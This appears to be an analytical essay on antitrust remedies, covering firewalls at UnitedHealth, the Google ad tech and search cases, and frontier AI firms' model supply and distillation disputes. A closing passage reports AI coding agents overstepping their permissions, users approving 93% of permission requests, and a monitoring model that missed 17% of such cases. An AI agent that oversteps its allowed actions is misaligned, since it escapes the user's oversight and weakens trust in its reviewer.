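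Judge Carl Nichols required proof that every link in the government's theory was likely. He assumed that Optum would gain some new data, but noted that it already worked for about 220 of the 230 U.S. insurers and received similar information from them. The government's data expert had not measured how much of Change's data would be new to Optum. Nichols reasoned that if Optum already had the means and motive to share rivals' data with UnitedHealthcare, its past behavior was a test of the theory. The trial record contained no example of Optum doing so.

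The judge agreed that UnitedHealth had a motive to help its insurer, UnitedHealthcare, in this way, but found that it had a stronger motive not to. Optum earned about $63 billion a year from customers outside the group. Three of the five largest outside customers of OptumInsight, its data unit, were among UnitedHealthcare's biggest rivals. Executives testified that all of this business depended on trust, and one rival had written that it was "highly confident" Optum wouldn't share its information.

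Optum's contracts also generally required it to take reasonable commercial steps to keep customers' data from UnitedHealthcare, and typically let insurers audit its protections. UnitedHealth had a firewall policy dating from 2007, and in May 2022, three months after the government sued, it issued another for the Change purchase. The new policy barred competing units from seeing outside customers' sensitive information and barred staff from using it to benefit those units. Nichols found no evidence of "a single instance in which these firewalls have been breached." The government objected that UnitedHealth could rewrite the policy later. Nichols replied that this was true in theory, but the government had to show it was likely.

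The prediction about innovation also lacked support from witnesses. Employees of the rival insurers Cigna, Aetna and Anthem testified that the merger wouldn't make their companies compete less. A former Cigna employee said insurers would be more careful about where they put their claims rules, but she was talking about ClaimsXten, which UnitedHealth had already agreed to sell. Nichols also rejected the foreclosure argument that UnitedHealth would withhold new claims software from rivals, partly because the software didn't exist yet.

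Nichols ordered UnitedHealth to go ahead with its planned sale of ClaimsXten to the private equity firm TPG and let it keep the rest of Change. He treated the firewall as evidence of how UnitedHealth would behave and didn't include it in the order, so UnitedHealth may amend it without asking the court.

### How much a clean record proves

Gautam Gowrisankaran, another of the government's experts, argued that misuse would cost UnitedHealth almost nothing because its customers would never find out. Nichols called this speculation. That dismissal is the weakest part of his reasoning, because the expected loss from misuse depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose misusing rivals' data would earn UnitedHealthcare $200 million, and exposure would cost Optum $5 billion in profit. Misuse would then pay if the chance of exposure were below 4%. If exposure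 drove away only a tenth of that business, the loss would be $500 million, and misuse would pay at any chance below 40%. Nichols had good evidence that the loss would be large, but he did not estimate the chance of exposure.

The lack of any recorded breach is stronger evidence that Optum has not misused data if an investigation would probably have uncovered misuse. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Optum has misused data should lower that figure to about 2% after a clean result if the investigation had a 90% chance of uncovering misuse, but only to about 18% if it had a 10% chance. The government had investigated for over a year and could demand internal documents, so its failure to find an example is much stronger evidence than a customer's would be.

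But misuse may leave no document. An Optum analyst who has learned which of a rival's rules save the most money could suggest a similar rule to UnitedHealthcare without sending anyone a file. A model trained on many insurers' claims could pass on the same knowledge. The 2022 policy forbids such use, but it is much easier to log who opened a record than where an idea came from.

In late 2022, ProPublica reported on internal documents about why UnitedHealth wanted to buy Change. In January 2020, the consulting firm McKinsey told UnitedHealth that it could use intelligence from Change's transactions to "optimize benefit design" for UnitedHealthcare. The deal team made a similar point to the chief executive that April, and a later memo listed "improved medical policy and benefit design" among the gains. According to another document, some of these uses could raise "antitrust concerns." In February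 2021, a senior executive wrote that firewalls shouldn't stop Optum and UnitedHealthcare from working together.

Nichols described the government's exhibits as mere references to data, which he thought unsurprising in companies that deal in data. That description does not fit the McKinsey presentation well, since designing benefits is an insurer's business and McKinsey named UnitedHealthcare as the company that would gain. Still, the documents do not prove a plan. An insurer can improve its benefits with broad statistics that expose no particular rival, and a company that writes down its antitrust concerns may intend to heed them.

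ProPublica also recalled a precedent that the trial didn't explore. Optum's data unit, then called Ingenix, ran a database that insurers used to set reimbursements for patients who saw out-of-network doctors. Insurers supplied the data, and a Senate panel concluded in 2009 that Ingenix let them remove high charges before submitting it. Suppose five doctors charge $100, $100, $110, $140 and $200, and an insurer pays 80% of the average. The average is $130, so the insurer pays $104, and a patient with a $130 bill owes $26. Without the $200 charge, the average is $112.50, the insurer pays $90, and the patient owes $40 and can't tell from her bill that a charge was removed.

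An investigation by New York's attorney general found that UnitedHealth took part in manipulating the data. Its executives admitted to the Senate that owning the database was a conflict of interest, and UnitedHealth agreed to hand it over to an independent nonprofit. This abuse differed from the one the government predicted in 2022, because the insurers cheated patients rather than one another. But it undercuts the argument that UnitedHealth's reputation would protect outsiders' interests in data it held.

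Later events at Change bear only indirectly on the prediction. In February 2024 criminals broke into its systems, and UnitedHealth shut the clearinghouse down. Many hospitals and practices went without payments for weeks, and the company later estimated that the attack had affected about 190 million people. The disruption suggests that many of Change's customers couldn't switch to another clearinghouse quickly, which matters because Nichols's argument relied on UnitedHealth's fear that customers would leave. Most of those stranded were doctors and hospitals, however, and rival insurers may find it easier to switch. Because outsiders carried out the attack, it is not evidence that Optum passed rivals' data to UnitedHealthcare.

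### A firewall with a monitor

Amazon sells its own goods and also runs the marketplace where independent sellers compete with it, so it can see which of their products sell, how many and at what price. The European Commission suspected Amazon of feeding this data into the systems that decide what its retail business stocks and charges. In December 2022 Amazon agreed to a firewall, supervised from outside the company, that bars its retail business from using sellers' non-public data, and the Commission closed the case without finding a violation.

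Amazon's promise lasts five years and covers automated tools as well as employees. An independent trustee monitors it, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its yearly turnover for breaking it. The trustee can inspect Amazon's systems, although sellers can't. An insurer that uses Optum, by contrast, has only the audit rights in its contract.

### Google on both sides of the auction

Most websites sell some of their advertising space in automated auctions while a page loads. The publisher uses an ad server to offer the space and choose the winning ad, an exchange collects the bids, and advertisers bid through a buying tool. Google owned the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords, so it chose the winning ad for the publisher, ran the auction and placed bids for advertisers, and it had data from all three products.

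In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law by acquiring and maintaining monopoly power, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment*. As Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, recounts, the ruling found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP and had made dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and steered auctions in its own favor. Three of them became well known:

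- First Look let AdX buy a space at a preset price before other exchanges could bid on it.
- Last Look let AdX see the best bid from rival exchanges before it placed its own.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for rival exchanges.

Two hypothetical sales show how Last Look worked. In each, a rival exchange bids $2.20 for an ad space. AdX has one advertiser willing to pay up to $2.40 for the first space and another willing to pay up to $4.00 for the second. If AdX's advertisers couldn't see the rival's bid, they would offer $1.90 and $3.00.

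| | AdX advertiser's limit | Its bid without Last Look | Publisher gets without Last Look | Publisher gets with Last Look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | $2.40 | $1.90 | $2.20 | $2.21 |
| Space 2 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.21 |
| Total | | | $5.20 | $4.42 |

With Last Look, AdX wins both spaces by bidding one cent more than the rival. The publisher loses 78 cents overall, and the rival loses a sale it would have won.

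None of the outsiders would see much wrong. The publisher sees two sales at a price slightly above the best rival bid, but can't see the $3.00 that nobody offered. The rival exchange sees that it lost, but its advertisers may have been less keen. AdX's advertisers got a bargain, so they have no reason to complain. Google could have measured the effect at any time by switching Last Look off for a random sample of auctions.

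A large publisher could have run a cruder test by hiding rivals' bids from AdX for a random half of its visitors and comparing its revenue from each half. The test would have required technical skill, a lot of traffic and some control over the ad server, which belonged to Google. Smaller publishers could at best have suspected something. News publishers became key witnesses in the case, but establishing what the policies did took a lawsuit with access to Google's internal records.

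Publishers who suspected a problem could correct it only by setting a minimum price for AdX alone. In the example, a $2.90 minimum would have sold space 1 to the rival for $2.20 and space 2 to AdX for $2.90, a total of $5.10. Google gave up Last Look in 2019 but introduced Unified Pricing Rules the same year. Under those rules, the $2.90 minimum would also have applied to the rival exchange, and space 1 would have gone unsold. The rules took away the publishers' means of correction, and Google could describe them as equal treatment.

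### New rules instead of a sale

The Justice Department and 17 states asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and DFP. She refused on September 2, 2026, in a two-page order that gave the parties 30 days to work out a final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In her full opinion, unsealed later that month, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

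Montoya, who disagrees with the decision, gives Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a breakup. Brinkema thought it would be complex and take Google a great deal of work. No company had committed to buying AdX, though interested ones testified that they couldn't commit before examining the business. Brinkema accepted Google's argument that courts don't order sales to remedy unlawful tying, and she expected rules on access and data to achieve the same result. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising.

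The new rules target the tie between AdX and DFP. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must connect both products to Prebid, the open-source standard for real-time bidding, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers. A publisher could therefore leave DFP without losing AdX's bids. Google has also agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to stop AdWords from bidding in ways that discriminate against other exchanges. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen.

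Some of these rules will be hard to check. Google may still steer AdWords bids to its own exchange and ad server if advertisers instruct it to do so to meet a target return. Many advertisers would give a general instruction to get the best return, and Google's software would then predict which exchange offers it. Advertisers can't see what they would have earned elsewhere. Brinkema also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, and that could discourage publishers from reporting problems. She imposed no data-sharing duties on DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers.

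The plaintiffs had warned that Google tended to replace each unpopular policy with another that had a similar effect, as it arguably did when it replaced Last Look. Brinkema answered that a remedy need not guarantee that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. A list of prohibited practices is a weak defense against a firm that can invent new ones, so the supervisors will have to judge the effects of new practices as well as check whether Google has resumed the old ones.

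As of December 2026, Google still owns all three products. The Justice Department said in September that it was considering its options. In October, publishers suing Google for damages in New York argued that its appeal was no reason to delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, points out that the European Commission takes the opposite view from Brinkema on the same conduct and holds that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. A European decision could therefore still force Google to sell part of the business.

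### Search data and the rivals who lack it

Google's search engine handled 89% of general searches in the US and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices. Google also owned the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and it paid Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. Apple received $20 billion in 2022. Judge Amit Mehta found that these agreements were exclusive in practice and illegally protected Google's monopoly.

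Mehta's findings on data are among the most detailed that a court has made about a data flywheel. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) quotes his rulings throughout, but it is defending the findings, so its emphasis is the government's. With each search, the search engine records what the user looked for, which result they clicked, how long they stayed on the page and whether they came back to try another. Search engines use these records to choose which pages to index, interpret misspelled queries, rank results and test new features.

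Half of all US searches went through the access points that Google's default agreements covered, and another fifth came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Better results and higher advertising income then helped Google pay for the next round of agreements.

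The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. He refused in September 2025, under a rule that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that the agreements had contributed significantly to Google's dominance but weren't the only reason for it. He banned the exclusive terms and let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as its partners can change the default every year.

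He then ordered Google to share two kinds of data with "qualified competitors," which can include AI companies. They must meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to invest and compete in the market. They get certain data on what users search for and click, and a one-time copy of certain data from Google's search index to help them start building their own. Google will be paid, and it doesn't have to share data that are largely the product of its own engineering. For five years it must also supply competitors with search results and text ads. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its searches in the first year, and the limit falls each year after that so that no one relies on Google permanently.

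Settling the details of the final judgment took another three months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia addressed its wording in a 95-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on December 5. In October 2026 Google told the court that the measures enforcers were then proposing went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

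Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google also objects that Mehta never estimated how many searches its rivals would have won without the agreements, and says a remedy should restore only that number. The government replies that nobody can reconstruct how a decade of competition would have gone, and that the firm that broke the law should bear the uncertainty.

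The government hasn't appealed the decision on Chrome, so this appeal can't lead to a sale, but it does want a ban on payments for default placement. Mehta had agreed that a ban could stimulate competition but feared it would hurt companies that depend on the money. The states argue that without it Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court hadn't scheduled a hearing when the government filed its brief on October 21, though the two sides had jointly asked for one to be held as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

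### What more data would do for a rival

The remedy will work only if extra data make a rival's search engine noticeably better and users then switch to it. Mehta found support for the first condition in Bing's results on Microsoft's Edge browser. Bing is the default there on Windows computers and gets more searches, and its results had become nearly as good as Google's. He also found that a search engine with little data gains a lot from a small addition.

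Simple statistics suggest that the gain depends on how common the search is. Suppose half of the people who see a particular result click on it, and a search engine estimates this share from its own records. The estimate's typical error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people observed. The table compares Google with a rival that has a sixteenth as much data.

| Search | People observed by Google | Google's typical error | People observed by the rival | Rival's typical error |
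|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 62,500 | 0.2 points |
| Uncommon | 1,600 | 1.25 points | 100 | 5 points |
| Rare | 16 | 12.5 points | 1 | 50 points |

A rival search engine already knows all it needs to about very common searches, so Google's records would help it most with rare ones, about which it knows almost nothing. But rare searches are also the most likely to identify the person who typed them, for instance because they include a name, an address or an unusual illness. A privacy standard that removed every search made by only a few people would remove much of what rivals need, so the privacy rules could determine how useful the remedy is.

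Users may also stay with Google even if a rival improves. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index, used AI to rank results and could answer 60% of searches itself. It still shut its search engine within four years, which Mehta attributed partly to its inability to get good distribution.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a 2025 paper by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, reports an experiment that also suggests data are only part of the problem. When the researchers asked Google users on desktop computers to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterward. Many people seem to have underestimated Bing because they had never really tried it. The researchers estimated that sharing Google's search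 and click data with Microsoft would have a limited effect on market shares.

This result supports measures that get people to try another search engine, such as changing the default, more than it supports data sharing. It is less informative about companies much smaller than Microsoft, which have more to gain from the data, and it provides little evidence about phones, where Google's lead is largest.

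### What outsiders can check, and at what cost

All three judges had to weigh how well a remedy would work against the disruption it would cause. The table also includes the sale of a business, which Nichols ordered for ClaimsXten and the other two judges refused to order.

| Remedy | What an outsider can check | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall (UnitedHealth) | Written policies, and access records if a contract allows an audit | Little money; blocks useful combinations of data along with harmful ones |
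| Rules for running a market (Google advertising) | Whether connections to rivals work, and how AdX bids in different places | Years of supervision, and disputes over new practices |
| Data sharing (Google search) | Whether the data arrive and improve a rival's results | Risk to users' privacy, and perhaps less reason to invest in collecting data |
| Sale of a business (ClaimsXten) | Who owns it | Disruption, the need for a buyer, and the loss of any benefits of common ownership |

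A firewall is the hardest safeguard for customers to verify. They can confirm that the policy exists, but they mostly have to trust that employees follow it. A trustee like Amazon's makes a firewall more credible, but would still struggle to detect an idea passed on in conversation.

Because the advertising remedy requires AdX to bid through other companies' ad servers, outsiders can now compare its bids across servers. A publisher could send a random half of its visitors to one of those servers and the other half to DFP. If AdX bid systematically less through the other server, the publisher would have evidence to bring to the monitor. Most publishers are too small to run this test well, but an ad server company with thousands of publishers could run it for them.

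A competitor that receives Google's data can measure the benefit by ranking a random sample of searches without it and checking whether users are less satisfied. The competitor can't easily tell whether Google has left anything out, though the technical committee can advise on this. Only companies that qualify receive the data, so the order wouldn't help an academic find out whether Google's results had become worse.

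A sale is easy to verify, but it is harder to carry out when the businesses are closely connected. ClaimsXten was an easy case because an earlier owner had sold it as a separate product for about a decade, it wasn't technically integrated with anything else, and about 375 employees were to move with it. Brinkema regarded AdX as a hard case. Because each connection makes a later sale look less practical, an integrated firm has a reason to connect its products as tightly as it can. US enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead.

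These remedies protect competitors, and other people benefit only if competition improves what they get. A firewall around Cigna's data doesn't help a patient whose claim UnitedHealthcare wrongly rejects, and it might even hurt her. Claims from many insurers could show which treatments UnitedHealthcare refuses and its rivals routinely approve, and those treatments would be a good place to look for wrongful denials. The firewall rightly stops Optum from giving UnitedHealthcare its rivals' records for this purpose, but an independent body could make the comparison without giving any insurer an advantage. Similarly, the nonprofit that took over the Ingenix data could calculate doctors' usual charges without having a stake in the result.

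## Frontier AI developers that also own products and usage data

Google kept its browser, search engine and advertising business in the two cases against it. It also develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available, and it makes the chips that run them, operates the cloud that hosts them, and owns the search and office software in which people use them. Other frontier developers own less of this chain, and some have been buying or building the parts they lack.

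### Who owns what

| Company | Data from users | Models | Main products | Distribution and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Searches, YouTube viewing, Gemini chats | Gemini | Search, Workspace, coding tools such as Jules | Android, Chrome, its own cloud and chips |
| SpaceX | Posts on X, Grok chats, coding sessions | Grok, Composer | X, Grok, Grok Build (formerly Cursor) | X and Cursor's customers; its own data centers |
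| OpenAI | ChatGPT chats, coding sessions | GPT-6 family | ChatGPT, Codex | ChatGPT and other firms' products; mostly rented computing |
| Anthropic | Claude chats, coding sessions | Claude | Claude, Claude Code | Cloud companies and other firms' products; mostly rented computing |
| Microsoft | Bing searches, GitHub activity | Its own, plus OpenAI's and others' | Office, GitHub Copilot | Windows, Office, its own cloud |
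| Meta | Posts on Facebook and Instagram, AI chats | Its own, including Llama | Meta AI inside its apps | Its apps; its own data centers |

The venture investor Tunguz divides the market for AI coding tools into three layers (computing, models and distribution) and says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic own all three. This overstates Anthropic's ownership of computing, since it signed a $45 billion multi-year deal for computing capacity with SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable.

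The deal makes SpaceX and Anthropic each other's suppliers. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, and Anthropic supplies Claude to SpaceX's coding tool, which competes with Claude Code. Cen and colleagues call a closed loop like this a cycle. They regard some cycles as signs of a healthy industry and others as possible signs of concentration. Each firm could hurt the other by cutting it off, which probably makes both more careful.

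### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the startup Anysphere. Programmers paid a monthly subscription and chose among models from several developers. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were paid for the computing these customers used. By June 2026, Cursor had annualized business revenue of roughly $2.6 billion, according to Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal*.

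OpenAI and Anthropic supplied Cursor with models but also competed with it by selling Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI had reportedly looked into buying Cursor in early 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Cursor reduced its dependence on both companies by training its own coding model, Composer, starting from Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. In March 2026 it introduced Composer 2, which it offered alongside the outside models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

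In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. It then had computing capacity and a model but few programmers among its customers. In April it agreed to work with Cursor under a deal that let it either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion. It chose to buy on June 16, two trading days after its stock market debut. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) attributes the purchase to Musk's wish to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools. In July the two companies released Grok 4.5, which they had built together.

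SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Cursor said it sold to get enough computing power to build models that were stronger and "more economical to run," according to Sunil (2026) in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*.

Regulators did little to slow SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), US agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large AI and technology deals in the first half of the year. On July 1 Australia's competition regulator announced that it would review the purchase, according to MLex's *SpaceX-Anysphere deal to be reviewed by Australia antitrust regulator* (2026). It noted that SpaceX already had a coding tool, Grok Build, for Grok and X subscribers. SpaceX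 completed the purchase six weeks later. The regulator had presumably cleared it, because Australian law bars companies from completing a merger under review until the regulator does so.

IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) argued in May that regulators had little reason to object to SpaceX's deal with Cursor, because it mainly joined a supplier of computing and models to a product that needed them. The article also argued that programmers had other coding tools and that SpaceX would still want to sell computing to rival developers. It saw little overlap between Cursor's Composer and SpaceX's Grok, and considered neither the best model available.

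This was a reasonable argument about what SpaceX would do as a supplier, but the threat to cut off supply came from OpenAI. After the purchase, OpenAI was selling its models to a direct competitor.

On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, proposed November 12 as the last day, and said it wouldn't provide future models, including Astra, its next and most capable one. Hours later Anthropic said it would increase computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Musk responded that he "couldn't care less," while Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, said his company was talking to OpenAI.

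The cutoff planned for November 12 never happened. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI temporarily extended access to its existing models while the talks continued. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build at the end of November. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement that covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, the agreement places stronger protections on how SpaceX's tool may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

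### Foreclosure or protection against copying

A developer that refuses to supply a rival may want to win the rival's customers, which is foreclosure. It may also want to stop the rival from copying its model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival that owns a coding tool is well placed to distill the supplier's model, because every answer the model gives the tool's users passes through the rival's software.

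OpenAI gave the second reason in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), which says that X broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Benzinga (2026), he testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. This is unusually good evidence for a fear of copying because it came from the buyer's own chief executive.

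The timing also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and it would have lost the right to cancel if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. Giving notice therefore made sense even if OpenAI hoped to negotiate.

But OpenAI also stood to gain customers. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. The withdrawal would also have been an incomplete defense against copying, because programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and the answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's software.

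Whether foreclosure would have been profitable depends on how many programmers would have switched from Cursor to Codex to keep using OpenAI's models. Suppose 100 programmers use those models in Cursor, and OpenAI earns $10 a month in profit from each of them and $40 from each Codex subscriber. Cutting off Cursor would lose OpenAI $1,000 a month, so it would gain only if more than 25 of the 100 moved to Codex. Cursor also offers Claude and Grok, so many would pick another model and stay. Anthropic's promise of more capacity made foreclosure less attractive to OpenAI.

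The December agreement fits the copying explanation somewhat better, because OpenAI dropped its plan to leave once it had stronger protections, and agreed to include the model it had most wanted to withhold. The agreement also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI used its threat to leave to get better terms. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the contract.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, an AI code editor, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was then reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," and that Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. After the OpenAI deal fell through, the startup Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access to Claude.

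In January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. The xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote in an internal memo that Cursor had explained this as a new Anthropic policy toward major competitors. Wu expected xAI's staff to become less productive, but thought the loss would push the company to build its own coding models. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor seven months later suggests he was right.

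| | Windsurf, June 2025 | xAI staff, January 2026 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who lost access, or was due to | An editor's customers | A rival developer's employees | An editor's customers |
| Notice | Less than a week | None reported | 76 days |
| Supplier's competing product | Claude Code | Claude models and Claude Code | Codex |
| Way around it | Pay Anthropic directly | Use other models | Pay OpenAI directly |
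| Likely motive | Both, plus scarce computing | Mainly to avoid helping a rival build models | Mainly copying, with a commercial benefit |

The Windsurf case looks most like foreclosure because Anthropic acted on reports of a sale that hadn't happened, had just released a competing product, and gave Windsurf's customers almost no time to adjust. The xAI case harmed few outsiders, because the people who lost access were building a competing model and could buy other tools.

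Anthropic has not followed one rule for supplying companies tied to its rivals. It stopped supplying Windsurf because a rival might buy it, but increased supply to Cursor after a rival had bought it. By then, Anthropic was renting a data center from Cursor's new owner. Mutual dependence seems to explain these choices better than a general policy on copying.

Customers had little legal protection in any of these cases. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that EU rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. A hospital or bank that had built a decision system on the withdrawn model would have to test a replacement before the deadline, and would make more errors if it ran out of time.

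### What user data do for a coding model

Programmers produce unusually useful training data because they react to almost every suggestion within seconds. Cursor described in September 2025 how it used these reactions to train Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. In Cursor's example, the training method gave the model 0.75 points when a programmer accepted a suggestion, took away 0.25 when the programmer rejected it, and gave nothing when the model stayed silent. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance therefore earned

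0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. This is the approval threshold from the insurance examples, with a missed suggestion costing three times as much as an unwanted one.

Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions that programmers rejected. Cursor could collect reactions to a new version and train the next within about two hours, and few other firms that use AI get feedback so quickly.

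Acceptance is still a proxy label. A programmer may accept code with a security flaw that nobody notices for a year, and a model trained only on acceptance learns to write code that looks right. The owner of an editor can reduce this problem by recording whether the code passed its tests, whether the programmer undid it an hour later and whether it was still there a month later. A developer that only sells access to its model sees the request and the answer, but usually not what happened to the code.

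SpaceX bought access to Cursor's usage data. Semafor expects the data to help Grok, which has lagged on coding, compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The data are also valuable because Cursor's customers used several developers' models for the same kind of work, so their records show where each rival's model fails, much as Change Healthcare's records contained rival insurers' claims.

Cursor's usage records mix programmers' behavior with model output, which contracts treat differently. Suppose a programmer using Cursor asks Claude to fix a bug, rejects the first answer and accepts the second. Cursor may use the programmer's choices if the programmer allows it, but Anthropic's terms don't let a competitor train on Claude's answers. Cursor could keep only the choices, but a model would learn little from them without the answers.

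### What the terms allow

Developers generally set different training terms for individuals and businesses. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked individual users whether to allow training, with the permission already switched on, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who left it on. The change covered coding sessions on individual accounts but didn't apply to business customers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change for individual users of its Copilot coding tool in April 2026. Cursor offered a privacy mode that kept a customer's code out of training.

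This division protects businesses' secrets, but it also means developers learn least from the uses that most affect other people. If a bank uses a frontier model to help assess loans, its contract will normally prevent the developer from seeing the applications or their outcomes. The developer can quickly fix a fault that annoys many individual users, because it has their chats, but it will find out about a fault that causes the bank to refuse good borrowers only if the bank notices and reports it.

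The terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also forbid customers to use their services or outputs to develop competing models, and OpenAI describes its own terms as similar to xAI's. This rule is hard to apply to a firm like Cursor, which sold other developers' outputs to programmers and trained a competing model for the same programmers. It is also hard to enforce, because few suppliers will ever get the kind of lawsuit testimony that gave OpenAI its best evidence against xAI.

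Copying can also happen indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. One of them was Moonshot AI, whose Kimi model was the starting point for Composer. If the accusation is right, some of Claude's abilities may have reached a competitor's coding model through a free download, and no contract with Cursor would have prevented it.

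A ban on competing use could also discourage scrutiny, because rival developers know best how to find a model's faults. When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude in August 2025, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is worth writing into contracts, because otherwise the supplier could withdraw it at any time.

### Who decides when the product is an agent

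An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases. Three parties share decision authority over it. The developer trains its default behavior and sets limits that nobody else can remove. A business that builds a product on the model gives it instructions. The user gives it tasks and approves some of its actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks their authority in that order, so a user can't override the business's restrictions. Anthropic uses a similar order.

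Suppose an airline tells its refund agent to approve any claim under $200 for a canceled flight. A passenger asks for $150 because the airline moved her flight by nine hours. The instructions don't mention moved flights, so the agent relies on its training, which the developer controls. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the developer holds the residual rights. The airline could take them back by writing a more detailed instruction, but only after it learned about the gap.

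When the developer also owns the product, as with Claude Code or Codex, it sets the defaults, writes the instructions and designs the approval screen. The user's approval is then the only decision made outside the firm, and it may be a weak check. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests may have been harmless, or users may have stopped reading them. Athey and colleagues' model predicts some inattention, because a person who almost never finds a problem has little reason to keep looking.

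Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. This moves decision authority from the user to the developer. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the reviewing model missed 17%. Users who approve nearly everything might well miss more. To find out, Anthropic would need to show them the same 52 cases, which it could do easily because it owns the model, the tool and the records.

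### Where a harmed person can complain

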